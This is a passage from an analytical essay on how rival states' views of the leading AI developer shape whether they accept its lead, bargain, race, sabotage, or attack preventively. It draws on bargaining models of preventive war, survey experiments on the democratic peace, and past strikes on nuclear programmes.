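# How rivals' view of the leading AI actor shapes acceptance, sabotage and preventive attack

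## The possible leaders in AI and the choices open to a rival

If one actor gets far ahead in artificial intelligence, other governments could accept the lead, try to catch up, or use force to stop it. Their choice depends partly on how large the lead is and what it lets its holder do. It may also depend on who the holder is, since the United States, China, a private company and an international organisation do not look equally dangerous from abroad.

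Suppose India, which has nuclear weapons, has none of the most advanced AI. Even if the AI were the same, Indian officials' concerns would depend on who held it, because they would expect each holder to behave differently. China and India fought a war over their border in 1962 and still dispute it, so a Chinese lead would make Indian officials worry about territory. India has no border dispute with the United States, but it is not a treaty ally either, and it might expect an American lead to bring pressure over trade or its purchases of Russian arms. If a company led, India could perhaps buy access, but its officials would worry about which government could give the company orders. If an international body led, much would depend on whether India had a vote and whether one member could take the body over.

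A state can expect different things from two possible leaders and still respond to both in the same way. India might fear a Chinese lead far more than an American one but act the same in either case, perhaps because it has no effective way to resist either. Or it might distrust anyone that powerful, because an actor that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength (political scientists call this the commitment problem). We therefore need to know whether the leader's identity changes what rivals fear, and whether the change is large enough to alter what they do. A rival here is any state that fears the leader's advantage and has some power to resist it.

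### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically important activity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that at least matches people, but some writers also use the term for superintelligence.

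A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state with little risk. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep that position indefinitely. The paper calls the worst use of this advantage "trampling", meaning that the leader threatens another country's survival. Much smaller leads could still be very valuable in trade or war.

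A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state bombs a half-built data centre because it might produce superintelligence in three years. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, as when a state fires on missile sites because it thinks a launch is hours away. The AI debate is mostly about preventive attack, because a rival that waited until the leader was ready to use a decisive advantage would be too late to stop it.

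### What a rival can do

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discuss several of the ways in which states might respond to one another's AI programmes. The main options, from the mildest to the most severe, are these:

1. Accept the lead. The rival lives with it, buys what access it can, and relies on its existing weapons and alliances for protection.
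2. Bargain. The rival offers its cooperation in return for something, such as a share of the technology, a right to inspect, or limits that bind both sides. The most ambitious bargain is the one Barnett and Scher favour, in which states build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development everywhere and then halt it until researchers have good reason to think it safe.
3. Race. Counter-racing means speeding up one's own AI programme because another actor is ahead. Patell and Guest warn that governments trying to keep pace might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly.
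4. Stay out of shared rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the contributors to the RAND collection, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. A rival could refuse to join, or join and ignore the standards.
5. Sabotage the leader's project. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage short of open war, for example a cyberattack on a data centre or the killing of key staff. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, would have rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening it.
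6. Attack openly, with missiles or other military force, and accept the risk of a wider war.

A rival can do several of these at once, such as racing while bargaining. The order is also approximate, because a reckless race could do more harm to the rival and everyone else than limited sabotage would.

Sabotage is usually harder to trace than open attack, which makes it harder to deter. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the source of a large missile strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack or an assassination might stay covert, and it is hard to deter an act with threats of punishment if the victim may never learn who did it. A government that would not dare to attack the leader openly might therefore still try sabotage.

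### Who leads in December 2026

American companies have the strongest public models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

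The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. This lag is the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

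The answer depends on the measure. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi got 55 on a different Artificial Analysis score at its launch in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap may matter more than the general one to a rival weighing its options, since hacking is a likely means of sabotage and also something a rival would fear from the leader.

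The gap could grow. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China also has much less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

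These figures describe publicly available models. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, and Raschka notes that some laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. A foreign intelligence service has to guess how large the true gap is, and officials who already distrust the leader will probably guess high.

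It is also unclear whom to call the present leader. A few American companies hold the lead in frontier AI, which no international body builds, but foreign governments may treat that lead as belonging to the United States. Patell and Guest give several reasons why they might: the US government can buy strategically important capabilities from companies that stay independent, it may become more closely tied to them over time, and adversaries may wrongly believe that close ties already exist.

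Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as medium if private companies go on developing AI with little government intervention, high if the US government runs a national project to gain control over AI worldwide, and low under an internationally agreed halt. They list "less international provocation" among the advantages of leaving the work to companies. These ratings are the opinions of two researchers who openly prefer the halt, and their scenarios differ in what the leader is trying to do as well as in who it is. A government project that aimed only to keep up might provoke rivals much less. Barnett and Scher also doubt that the company-led world can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to military and economic power.

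### Whether a lead could be decisive

A lead of three months, or even nine, is short by the standards of military technology. It might still be enough, the argument goes, because AI that helps to build better AI could turn a small lead into a very large one. Patell and Guest write that the only country with such systems might design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run highly effective influence campaigns abroad. Some writers, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, go further and claim that such a country could upset nuclear deterrence and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

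In his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons make this unlikely. A state whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike can destroy some of an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not forced it to give up its nuclear programme. A country with superintelligence and a much richer economy would face the same problem if it invaded a nuclear power.

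To get around the problem, the leader would have to destroy the other side's weapons before anyone could fire them, or stop whatever was left. Fearon lists ways a defender could counter this, even without advanced AI of its own. It could cut its command systems off from outside networks, use decoys, and make some choices at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict them. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory ahead of time. The leader could never test the whole operation under real conditions, so it could hardly tell whether its AI's forecast of success was right. Fearon means the argument to cover superintelligence as well as today's systems, because greater intelligence does not simply remove the lack of information or the difficulty of the task.

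Most states have no nuclear weapons, so this argument applies to them only if a nuclear power is willing to protect them. It also covers only invasion and interests that a government would risk nuclear war to defend, so the leader could still get its way in many smaller disputes. Fearon admits that he does not know what could be done about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he suspects that nuclear strategy would then be among the lesser worries. If AI did weaken a state's ability to retaliate, he expects a costly and possibly dangerous arms race to restore it. Still, a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power looks improbable, because nearly everything would have to go right for the attacker, while the defender needs only a few weapons to get through. Patell and Guest likewise say that a set of demanding technical conditions would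 all have to hold.

Rivals may act on the fear of such an advantage even if it is impossible. Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it has a motive for preventive attack. Patell and Guest add that such a government might see nuclear escalation as a risk worth taking. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Uncertainty also makes the leader's identity matter more, since a government that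 doesn't know the leader's capabilities must rely more on its opinion of the leader.

Patell and Guest list three things an adversary of the United States may be unsure of: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would then want to trample the adversary. The same list applies to any leader, and multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough measure of a rival's fear. For illustration, a government might think there is a 40% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the leader will get it. If it thinks one possible leader would then trample it with a probability of 30% and another with a probability of 60%, the overall danger is 6% from the first and 12% from the second. If the government saw only a 5% chance that such an advantage is possible, the totals would be 0.75% and 1.5%.

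In both versions, the government sees the less trusted leader as twice as dangerous. Whether it would treat the two leaders differently depends on the level of danger at which it would attack. If that level is 10%, it would attack only the less trusted leader in the first version, while in the second it would respond to both in the same way.

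## When attacking looks better to a rival than waiting

How much danger a rival will tolerate before attacking depends on what it expects to lose by waiting and what it would lose by attacking. Political scientists worked out much of this logic before anyone applied it to AI, because states have often had to decide whether to fight a neighbour that was growing stronger.

War between rational states is puzzling. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would suffer losses worth 20 either way, so each can expect 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus 20). Any split that gives each side more than 30, such as an equal one, would leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such deals exist under very broad conditions, so anyone explaining a war has to show what kept the two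 sides from making one.

He finds two convincing answers. States may misjudge each other because they bluff about their strength and resolve in order to get better terms. Or they may both see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called the commitment problem.

Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. A state that is gaining power does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later. But once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority can hold it to the old ones. The other state knows this and may fight while its chances are still good.

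A state in decline may therefore attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon gives the example of the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. A state with far better AI than everyone else might likewise get its way on trade or borders without using force.

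### How large a shift in power leads to war

Fearon sets out the argument in a simple model. A leader and a rival divide a prize worth 1 in every period (say, every year), for ever. Each year the leader proposes a split, and the rival either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes the whole prize from then on. The model needs four quantities:

- p is the rival's chance of winning a war now.
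- D is the amount by which that chance will fall next year, when the leader has become stronger. After that it stays the same.
- δ is the value today of a prize worth 1 next year. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream of future prizes is worth 1/(1−δ), or 10.
- c is the cost of a war to the rival, which it pays once.

The rival compares fighting now with the best it could get by waiting:

1. If it fights now, it can expect p/(1−δ) − c.
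2. If it fights next year, it can expect only (p−D)/(1−δ) − c. The leader knows this and will offer just enough to prevent a war, so peace from next year on is worth the same amount to the rival.
3. The most the leader can offer this year is the whole prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(p−D)/(1−δ) − c].
4. The rival fights if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 3, which simplifies to:

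δD/(1−δ) > (1−p) + (1−δ)c

The left side is the rival's loss of bargaining power, added up over all future years. The right side is the two benefits of waiting: the rival gets all of this year's prize instead of only a chance of winning it in a war, and it puts off the cost of war for a year.

Suppose the rival has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), δ is 0.9 and c is 1. The left side is then 9D and the right side is 0.6, so war follows if D is more than about 0.067. If the rival expects its chance of winning to drop from 50% to 43%, it attacks even if the leader hands over everything in dispute this year, because fighting now is worth 4 to the rival and waiting is worth at most 3.97.

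Such a small drop is enough because it is permanent and happens all at once. If the rival's chances fell by half a point a year, the leader could compensate the rival for each year's loss out of that year's prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore stresses that the shift must be rapid as well as large. AI could produce such a shift if it sped up its own development, since a rival might then lose in one year what it would once have lost over decades.

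Raising the cost of war, c, from 1 to 3 in the example raises the drop needed for war only from about 0.07 to 0.09. But once c reaches 4, no drop is large enough, because fighting is then worth no more than a single year's prize, which the leader can hand over. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than 4, which is only two-fifths of the value of everything in dispute.

Powell shows that the same logic applies to coups and civil wars. In each case, two sides share a stream of benefits and cannot commit to how they will divide them in the future. Either side can use force to secure a share, but fighting destroys some of the benefits. Bargaining fails when the amount one side could secure by force grows, within a single period, by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

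In his version of preventive war, fighting destroys a fixed fraction f of the prize in every later year, so the destruction matters even to states that care a great deal about the future. For these states, war follows when D(1−f) is greater than f, where D is the drop in the rival's chance of winning. If war destroyed a tenth of the prize, D would have to exceed about 0.11. If it destroyed a third, D would have to exceed 0.5, which is impossible for a rival that starts with even odds.

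### Where the leader's identity enters

These conditions do not include the leader's identity. Fearon assumes that the two states know each other's motives perfectly and that the motives never change. Any state in the growing state's position would press its advantage because it can, so the growing state need not be unusually greedy. If the United States, China and an international body would each cause the same drop in a rival's chances, the rival would treat them alike.

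Fearon illustrates this with the origins of the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into one whether or not it wanted conquest. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

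The leader's identity can still matter indirectly, through the size of the prize, because c measures the cost of war relative to what is in dispute. If India's disputes with the United States were worth only a quarter as much to it as its disputes with China, the same war would have a c of 1 under a Chinese lead and 4 under an American one. India would then not attack if the United States led, even if it trusted both countries equally.

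Real governments are also unsure of each other's motives, and what they learn can change their decisions. Powell describes how British officials in the 1930s did not know how much Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior diplomat thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but would not assume it. Britain and France kept making concessions. When Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly sure that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy Hitler, and in 1939 it went to war.

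### Adding doubt about the leader's intentions

A simple calculation can include this doubt. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would abuse a decisive advantage, and V the rival's loss if it did. Let d be the chance that the leader gets such an advantage, s the chance that an attack works, and c the rival's total loss from attacking, including retaliation and lost trade.

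If the rival waits, its expected loss is dqV. If it attacks, it pays c for certain and still faces the original danger if the attack fails, so its expected loss is c + (1−s)dqV. Attacking is better when dsqV is greater than c, or:

q > c/(dsV)

The right side is the attack threshold. The rival prefers attacking to waiting when it believes the probability of abuse is higher than this. The example at the end of the previous section, in which a government attacked once the overall danger reached 10%, fits this rule if an attack is certain to work and would harm the government a tenth as much as the abuse would.

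Patell and Guest derive a simpler threshold, c/V, in an appendix on signalling. They treat the advantage as certain and assume that an attack would prevent the abuse, so d and s are both 1. The rival believes that the leader is restrained today but might become aggressive by the time it has the advantage, because different people could come to power or the same people could change their aims. If c is 10 and V is 100, a chance of more than 10% that the leader will become aggressive is enough to make the rival attack. A rival therefore has to judge the leader's future government as well as its present one, which makes a good reputation less useful.

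In the table, c is 10 and V is 100 throughout. The two possible leaders have the same chances of abuse as in the previous section, 0.3 and 0.6. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

| Rival's view of AI and of an attack | d | s | Attack threshold | More trusted leader (q = 0.3) | Less trusted leader (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage unlikely, attack unreliable | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.83 | Wait | Wait |
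| Both somewhat likely | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Wait | Attack |
| Advantage very likely, attack reliable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.14 | Attack | Attack |

The rival treats the two leaders differently only in the middle row. With the other quantities fixed, the leader's identity changes what the rival does only if it moves q across the threshold. A rival that doubts AI can give anyone a decisive advantage will tolerate even a leader it distrusts, but a rival convinced of the danger and confident in its missiles will attack even a leader it mostly trusts, unless the leader can bring q down to 0.14.

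If the threshold is above 1, the rival never attacks. In the bottom row this happens when c is above 72, for instance because the rival expects nuclear retaliation.

### Which values are realistic

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a high threshold. It argues that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which means a low d. It also argues that a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless is hard to imagine, which means a high c. Fearon's later argument about nuclear weapons, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also suggests a low d for a rival whose own weapons would survive a first strike. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, is more worrying. It applies the 1995 theory to superintelligence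 and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war.

The high threshold looks more plausible for open war between nuclear powers today, but part of the case for it may not last. Officials can dismiss superintelligence only while they see little evidence of it, so their view could change quickly. The danger of nuclear retaliation would remain even if it did.

That cost depends on who the leader is. A company or an international body has no nuclear weapons, so c might be lower for an attack on its data centres than for one on a nuclear power, unless a state with such weapons was ready to defend it. In the middle row of the table, cutting c from 10 to 3 would lower the threshold from 0.33 to 0.10. A rival would then attack an international body even if it put the chance of abuse at only 0.15, but would not attack a nuclear-armed leader with a q of 0.3.

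The rival's decision also depends a good deal on what counts as abuse. Fearon's growing state only drives a harder bargain, which a rival should expect from almost any leader. Trampling is far worse, and the risk of it could depend heavily on who the leader is. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from hard bargaining alone. With d at 0.9 and s at 0.8, preventing that would be worth 14.4, which is more than the 10 it would lose by attacking, so it would attack even if it were certain that the leader would never trample anyone. If it would lose only 10 from hard bargaining, preventing that would be worth 7.2, and its decision would depend on how much it feared trampling. A rival's opinion of the leader's character can therefore matter more when it would lose less from hard bargaining alone.

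Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up or find another source of strength. It would then need to trust the leader for only a few years. The shorter period of danger also makes V smaller, which raises the threshold.

### What the threshold leaves out

Every quantity in the rule is the rival's estimate, and the leader may misjudge those estimates badly. Fearon writes that Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Russia refused to compromise because it did not believe Japan would dare to fight. Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia would not have believed Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing Japan's plan would have helped Russia to defeat it. A rival that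 had found a way to cripple the leader's data centres would have the same difficulty. It could not prove that s was high without revealing the method, so the leader might carry on without knowing that it was close to being attacked.

The rule also treats a state as a single person who suffers all the losses from an attack. Soldiers and citizens suffer most of them, so the leaders who order the attack may act as if c were small. Powell describes another possibility, in which power shifts between factions within a country and the factions cannot trust each other to share its wealth. Their conflict can lead to a foreign war that the country would have avoided if it had acted as one.

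With several rivals, each may hope that another will attack and suffer the consequences. A successful attack could also pass the lead to whoever was in second place. India would gain little by destroying a Chinese project if it feared the American one just as much. If the runner-up would get the same advantage, the rival attacks only if its q for the present leader exceeds its q for the next one by more than c/(dsV). In the bottom row of the table, it would still attack the less trusted leader if the more trusted one was next in line, because the difference of 0.3 is above 0.14. It would no longer attack the more trusted leader if the less trusted one was next. With two strong contenders, who leads can therefore determine whether the rival attacks, even when it would attack either under the basic rule.

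The leader could reduce a rival's motive to attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. Fearon notes that growing powers in Europe sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. But waiting can be expensive if the rival has to keep spending to protect itself. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

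The threshold for sabotage may be much lower than the one for open attack. Karl Mueller observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a low-cost attack can be tempting even if it is very unlikely to succeed. The rival in the top row of the table would not openly attack either leader. But if it could try a cyberattack with a cost of only 0.5 and a one-in-ten chance of working, its threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.17, and it would try the cyberattack on both.

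## Evidence that the leader's identity changes the fear it causes

The previous section's calculations assumed that a rival might think one leader twice as likely as another to abuse a decisive advantage. Governments and citizens do make such distinctions, but the evidence concerns navies and nuclear weapons, since no state has yet had a decisive lead in AI. It is less clear how often these distinctions have determined whether one state attacked another.

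### Theories of what makes a state threatening

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states ally against whichever state is most threatening, whereas many political scientists had assumed that they ally against the strongest. He supported this with a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. In his balance-of-threat theory, how threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem.

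Only the last of these is about the leader's aims. China borders India, so Indian officials would have reason to fear Chinese AI more than American AI even if they believed both governments wanted the same things. Distance may matter less for AI than for armies, because a cyberattack can reach Delhi as easily from California as from Beijing. But much of a government's fear of a neighbour with better AI is that the neighbour's soldiers will use it.

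Walt's theory is hard to test because scholars often have to infer perceived intentions from the behaviour they want to explain. For example, if a state allies against its neighbour, they may conclude that it saw the neighbour as aggressive.

Alexander Wendt gives intentions a larger role. He is a constructivist, who thinks states' interests and enmities depend on their ideas about each other. In *Constructing International Politics* (Wendt, 1995), he observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. The British weapons could do far more damage, so the difference must come from how likely each country is to use its weapons. If damage rose in proportion to the number of weapons, American officials would have to think North Korea at least a hundred times as likely as Britain to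 attack. But the first few weapons matter most, so a smaller ratio would be enough.

Wendt was arguing with John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks that states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them. Mearsheimer holds that a government can count another state's missiles but can never be certain of its intentions, which may also change. He concludes that a cautious government should judge other states by what they can do.

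A government can be unsure of both Britain's and North Korea's intentions and still think one is much more likely to attack, so uncertainty does not make all leaders equally dangerous. Mearsheimer's argument is strongest when a lead might be permanent, because a rival would then have to trust every future government of the leading country.

### The British navy before 1914

In a January 1907 memorandum, the British Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe made an early case that a leading state's identity matters. Britain had the world's largest navy, which made it in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast. Crowe thought that other countries would normally combine against a state in this position, and would tolerate it only if its policy served interests that most of them shared. He believed that Britain met this condition by supporting free trade and the independence of smaller nations.

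Although Crowe judged Britain by its aims, he judged Germany by its strength. He considered whether Germany was deliberately trying to dominate Europe and the seas or was only drifting without a clear plan, and concluded that Britain did not need to decide, because Germany would be just as dangerous either way if it became that powerful.

This was partly bias, but the two countries also differed militarily. Germany had the strongest army in Europe, while Britain's was too small to conquer a major power on the continent. Other states could therefore have tolerated the British navy because of Britain's weakness on land, whatever they thought of its intentions.

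Germany's naval build-up counts against Crowe's account of Britain. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to create a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted the fleet to be strong enough to deter even Britain from war. Germany traded heavily with Britain and its empire, but German leaders did not want to depend on British goodwill. Some also feared that Britain would destroy the fleet before Germany could finish it, recalling Britain's 1807 attack on Copenhagen to seize the Danish fleet.

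France and Russia fit Crowe's account better. They had been Britain's main naval rivals in the 1890s, and France settled its colonial disputes with Britain in 1904 and Russia in 1907. But both had more to fear from Germany, which was closer and had an army better able to invade them, and Russia had just lost most of its fleet in a war with Japan. Walt's theory therefore explains their choice even if they did not find British policy especially attractive. Whether states accept a leader may depend on which other states they fear.

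### Experiments on public support for an attack

Britain and Germany differed in many ways, so we cannot tell from their history which difference mattered. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read versions of a story that differ in one detail.

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013) by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, who surveyed people in Britain and the United States. Respondents read about a foreign country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon, then said whether they would support a military strike to stop it. Tomz and Weeks varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally and whether it was a major trading partner.

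About 1,270 Americans were less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale of support. They thought a democracy was less threatening and attacking it was less moral, but the country's regime had little effect on how much they expected the attack to cost or whether they thought it would succeed. This suggests that a country's identity directly affects how much people fear it, though some of the difference in support comes from moral reluctance, which would make people less willing to attack even a country they feared.

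In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (2024), Bassan-Nygate, Renshon, Weeks and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies. They told all respondents that the target was not an ally or a major trading partner, and varied only its regime. They also asked whether respondents would support joining an international mission against the target. All figures in the table are on a five-point scale.

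| Country | Change in support if the target is a democracy | Average support for an attack | Average support for joining an international mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | −0.33 | 3.99 | 4.17 |
| Germany | −0.24 | 2.59 | 3.14 |
| United States | −0.24 | 3.42 | 3.91 |
| Brazil | −0.21 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Japan | −0.10 | 2.33 | 3.12 |
| Nigeria | −0.09 | 3.33 | 4.19 |
| India | −0.01 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
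| All seven | −0.18 | 3.21 | 3.75 |

The average effect is less than half of what Tomz and Weeks first found, and in Nigeria and India it is too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason for the Indian result is that Indian respondents expressed the weakest support for democratic norms of the seven groups. Another is that Pakistan has had elected governments for much of its history and has still fought India. The United States therefore could not count on Indians to trust it with powerful AI just because it is a democracy.

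Support for an attack depended much more on the attacker's country than on the target's regime. It averaged 1.66 points higher in Israel than in Japan, about nine times the average effect of calling the target a democracy. The prospect of an international mission raised support by about half a point, though this comparison is weaker because the same people answered both questions. Knowing who a rival is and whether others would join it may be more useful for predicting whether it will attack an AI leader than knowing whether the leader is democratic.

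Chinese respondents were also less likely to support attacking a democracy, even though China is not one. Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, gave them a similar story, and 32.9% supported an attack on a democracy, compared with 38.8% for a non-democracy. An alliance with China had about the same effect (33.3% supported attacking an ally, and 38.5% a country that was not an ally), while trade made almost no difference. Support was 30.7% if the target was both a democracy and an ally, and 41.9% if it was neither.

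The effect was no larger among Chinese respondents who spoke a foreign language, had recently been abroad or had friends who had lived abroad. One would expect it to be larger in these groups if it depended on a Western idea of democracy, so this is some evidence against the explanation that Chinese respondents understood "democracy" differently.

Another experiment gave a different result for China. *How ‘Democratic’ is the Democratic Peace* (Suong, Desposato and Gartzke, 2020) found that Brazilians were less willing to attack democracies than non-democracies. Chinese respondents showed no such reluctance when the story specified whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. In both countries, UN approval affected support for an attack more than the target's regime did. Some of the Chinese respondents to the earlier survey may have assumed that the UN would be less likely to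 approve an attack on a democracy. If so, they were responding to the political backlash they expected from attacking rather than to fear of the target.

People would already have opinions about any real country that led in AI. *Public Opinion, Rivalry, and the Democratic Peace* (Kim, Kim and Kwak, 2024) found that people in South Korea were generally less willing to strike democracies, but that this reluctance was much weaker if they saw the target as a rival. The experiments with unnamed countries may therefore overstate how much a democratic government would reassure states that already distrust it.

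#### Whether the word "democracy" suggests race

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, explained the American results differently. They argued that Americans who read about a "democracy" imagine a mostly white population and are more reluctant to attack white people. If so, the experiments would show little about trust in democratic governments.

This explanation holds only if the word "democracy" makes people think of a white population and if they are less willing to attack one. Tomz and Weeks dispute both claims in their reply, *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025). They reviewed answers to an earlier survey that asked people to describe the country in the story in their own words. Nobody mentioned skin colour, and on average fewer than one person in twenty used any ethnic or geographic term. When asked directly about the country's population, people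 did guess that a democracy was more likely to be white, but the question itself may have made them think about race.

The experiments by Rathbun and colleagues also specified the race of the target's population. Tomz and Weeks found that support for an attack was not significantly higher when the population was mostly non-white, and that people who knew the population's race were still less willing to attack democracies. They were defending their own earlier work, but the second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that race explains most of democracy's effect.

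All of these surveys asked members of the public, who do not order attacks. Governments often plan raids on nuclear sites in secret, so public opinion may influence their decisions only if they worry about the reaction afterwards. Officials also know far more about a real adversary than a survey can convey in a few lines, so a single fact such as its type of government might matter less to them.

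### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments' responses to each other's nuclear programmes are better evidence of how officials decide. A state building nuclear weapons will soon be harder to attack, and its rivals have often considered acting first. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities.

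Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a country, or consider attacking it, if they had a history of violent conflict with it. The estimated coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other researchers later obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers, who would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough.

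Some of the main cases appear below. The reasons listed for restraint include military and political obstacles, because either could have stopped a state from attacking a country it feared.

| Programme | Potential attacker | Relationship | Obstacles to an attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, around 1950 | United States | Allies | It would have wrecked the alliance | Tolerated |
| France, around 1960 | United States | Allies | It would have wrecked the alliance | Tolerated |
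| Soviet Union, late 1940s and 1950s | United States | Rivals | The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe | Some officials urged an attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Enemies in the Korean War | High expected military costs | Considered and rejected |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Enemies in the Korean War | High expected military costs | Considered, then a diplomatic deal |
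| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Enemies in past wars | One main reactor, so few | Attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Enemies in past wars | One main reactor, so few | Attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Long-standing enemies | Several sites, some deep underground | Attacked |

The nuclear programmes of American allies show the influence of identity most clearly. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. The United States was easily strong enough to do so, and Britain had no nuclear weapons until 1952. American officials did not always welcome the British and French programmes, but they did not expect either country to attack the United States.

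The United States tolerated the British bomb because Britain was a friend. The Soviet Union saw both Britain and France as hostile powers, yet Fuhrmann mentions no Soviet plan to attack their nuclear facilities. The two countries' identity probably mattered less to Moscow than the risk that attacking either would lead to war with the United States.

A rival that is only mildly hostile may be far from willing to attack. Israel, for example, had poor relations with Algeria, whose government may have wanted nuclear weapons, but did not attack it. Fuhrmann thinks one reason is that the two countries had never fought a major war.

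#### When relations changed

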